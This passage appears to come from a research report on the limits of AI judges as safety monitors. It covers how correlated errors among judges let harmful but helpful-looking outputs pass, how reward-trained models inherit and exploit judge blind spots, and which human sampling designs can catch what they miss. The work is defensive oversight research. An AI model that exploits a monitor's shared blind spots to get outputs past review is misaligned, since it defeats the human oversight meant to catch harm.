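The most serious objection to relying on an AI judge is that it may make the same mistakes as the proxy score. A looser setting favours outputs with high scores. If harmful outputs score well because they look helpful, a judge built on a similar model may pass them for the same reason. The judge would then be least sensitive at the looser setting, which developers most need to check.

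There is good evidence that AI judges share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and checked their choices against trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers also made ten judges by giving each of five smaller open models two kinds of prompt. These judges were less accurate and shared fewer errors, but together they still provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

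*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another kind of automatic grader tend to be wrong on the same cases.

Training can then reinforce a shared mistake. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when an AI judge supplies the reward, the trained model inherits the judge's blind spots, and that using several judges instead of one does not prevent this. Dandapanthula and colleagues similarly found that labels on baseline outputs did not stop a judge's errors from being exploited.

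Developers cannot detect a mistake that all the judges share by looking for disagreement among them, as Afrin and Shihab prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if the answer really were that much better and the judges shared no mistake. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the group of judges to tell the two cases apart.

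Afrin and Shihab also prove that if errors are light-tailed, picking the best of K answers overstates quality by at most a constant plus a term proportional to √(ln K). Going from the best of 50 to the best of 100, roughly the same as moving from the top 2% to the top 1%, raises that term by only about 8%. This is reassuring about average quality, but the harm rate can still double.

The effect of a judge's blind spot depends on how the review is designed. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 80% at the top 2% setting but only 40% at the top 1%. Developers who assumed 80% for both would estimate a harm rate of 0.0005 at each, and would miss that the true rate is twice as high at the top 1%. Enriched sampling would still give the right answer on average, because people also read 1 in 20 of the passed outputs. But at the top 1%, a random sample would need only about 1.4 times as many judgments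 as enriched sampling, instead of 3.5 times. If the judge missed every harmful output, enriched sampling would need 19% more judgments than a random sample.

A random sample of the passed outputs is therefore the best protection, and developers need one from each setting. They can make it more efficient by reading more of the passed outputs with the highest proxy scores, where shared mistakes are most likely. A small set of trusted labels, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, is useful for finding common errors but not rare harms, because a small random set will usually contain none.

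Adding a different kind of judge can also help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones. Suppose each of two judges misses 20% of harmful outputs, and people read everything that either one flags. With a correlation of 0.56, 13% of harmful outputs get past both judges, compared with 5% at a correlation of 0.07. If each judge flags a different 1% of outputs, the saving from enriched sampling rises from a factor of 3.5 to 4.2 at the higher correlation and to 7.6 at the lower one. These correlations come from choices between two answers, so developers would have to measure them again for judgments of harm.

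Where possible, the outside evidence should come from something other than a language model. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing an exact check, such as running a program's tests, with a judge that had no part in the optimisation. For harms that no program can check, people have to provide that evidence, including by reading outputs that every judge has passed.
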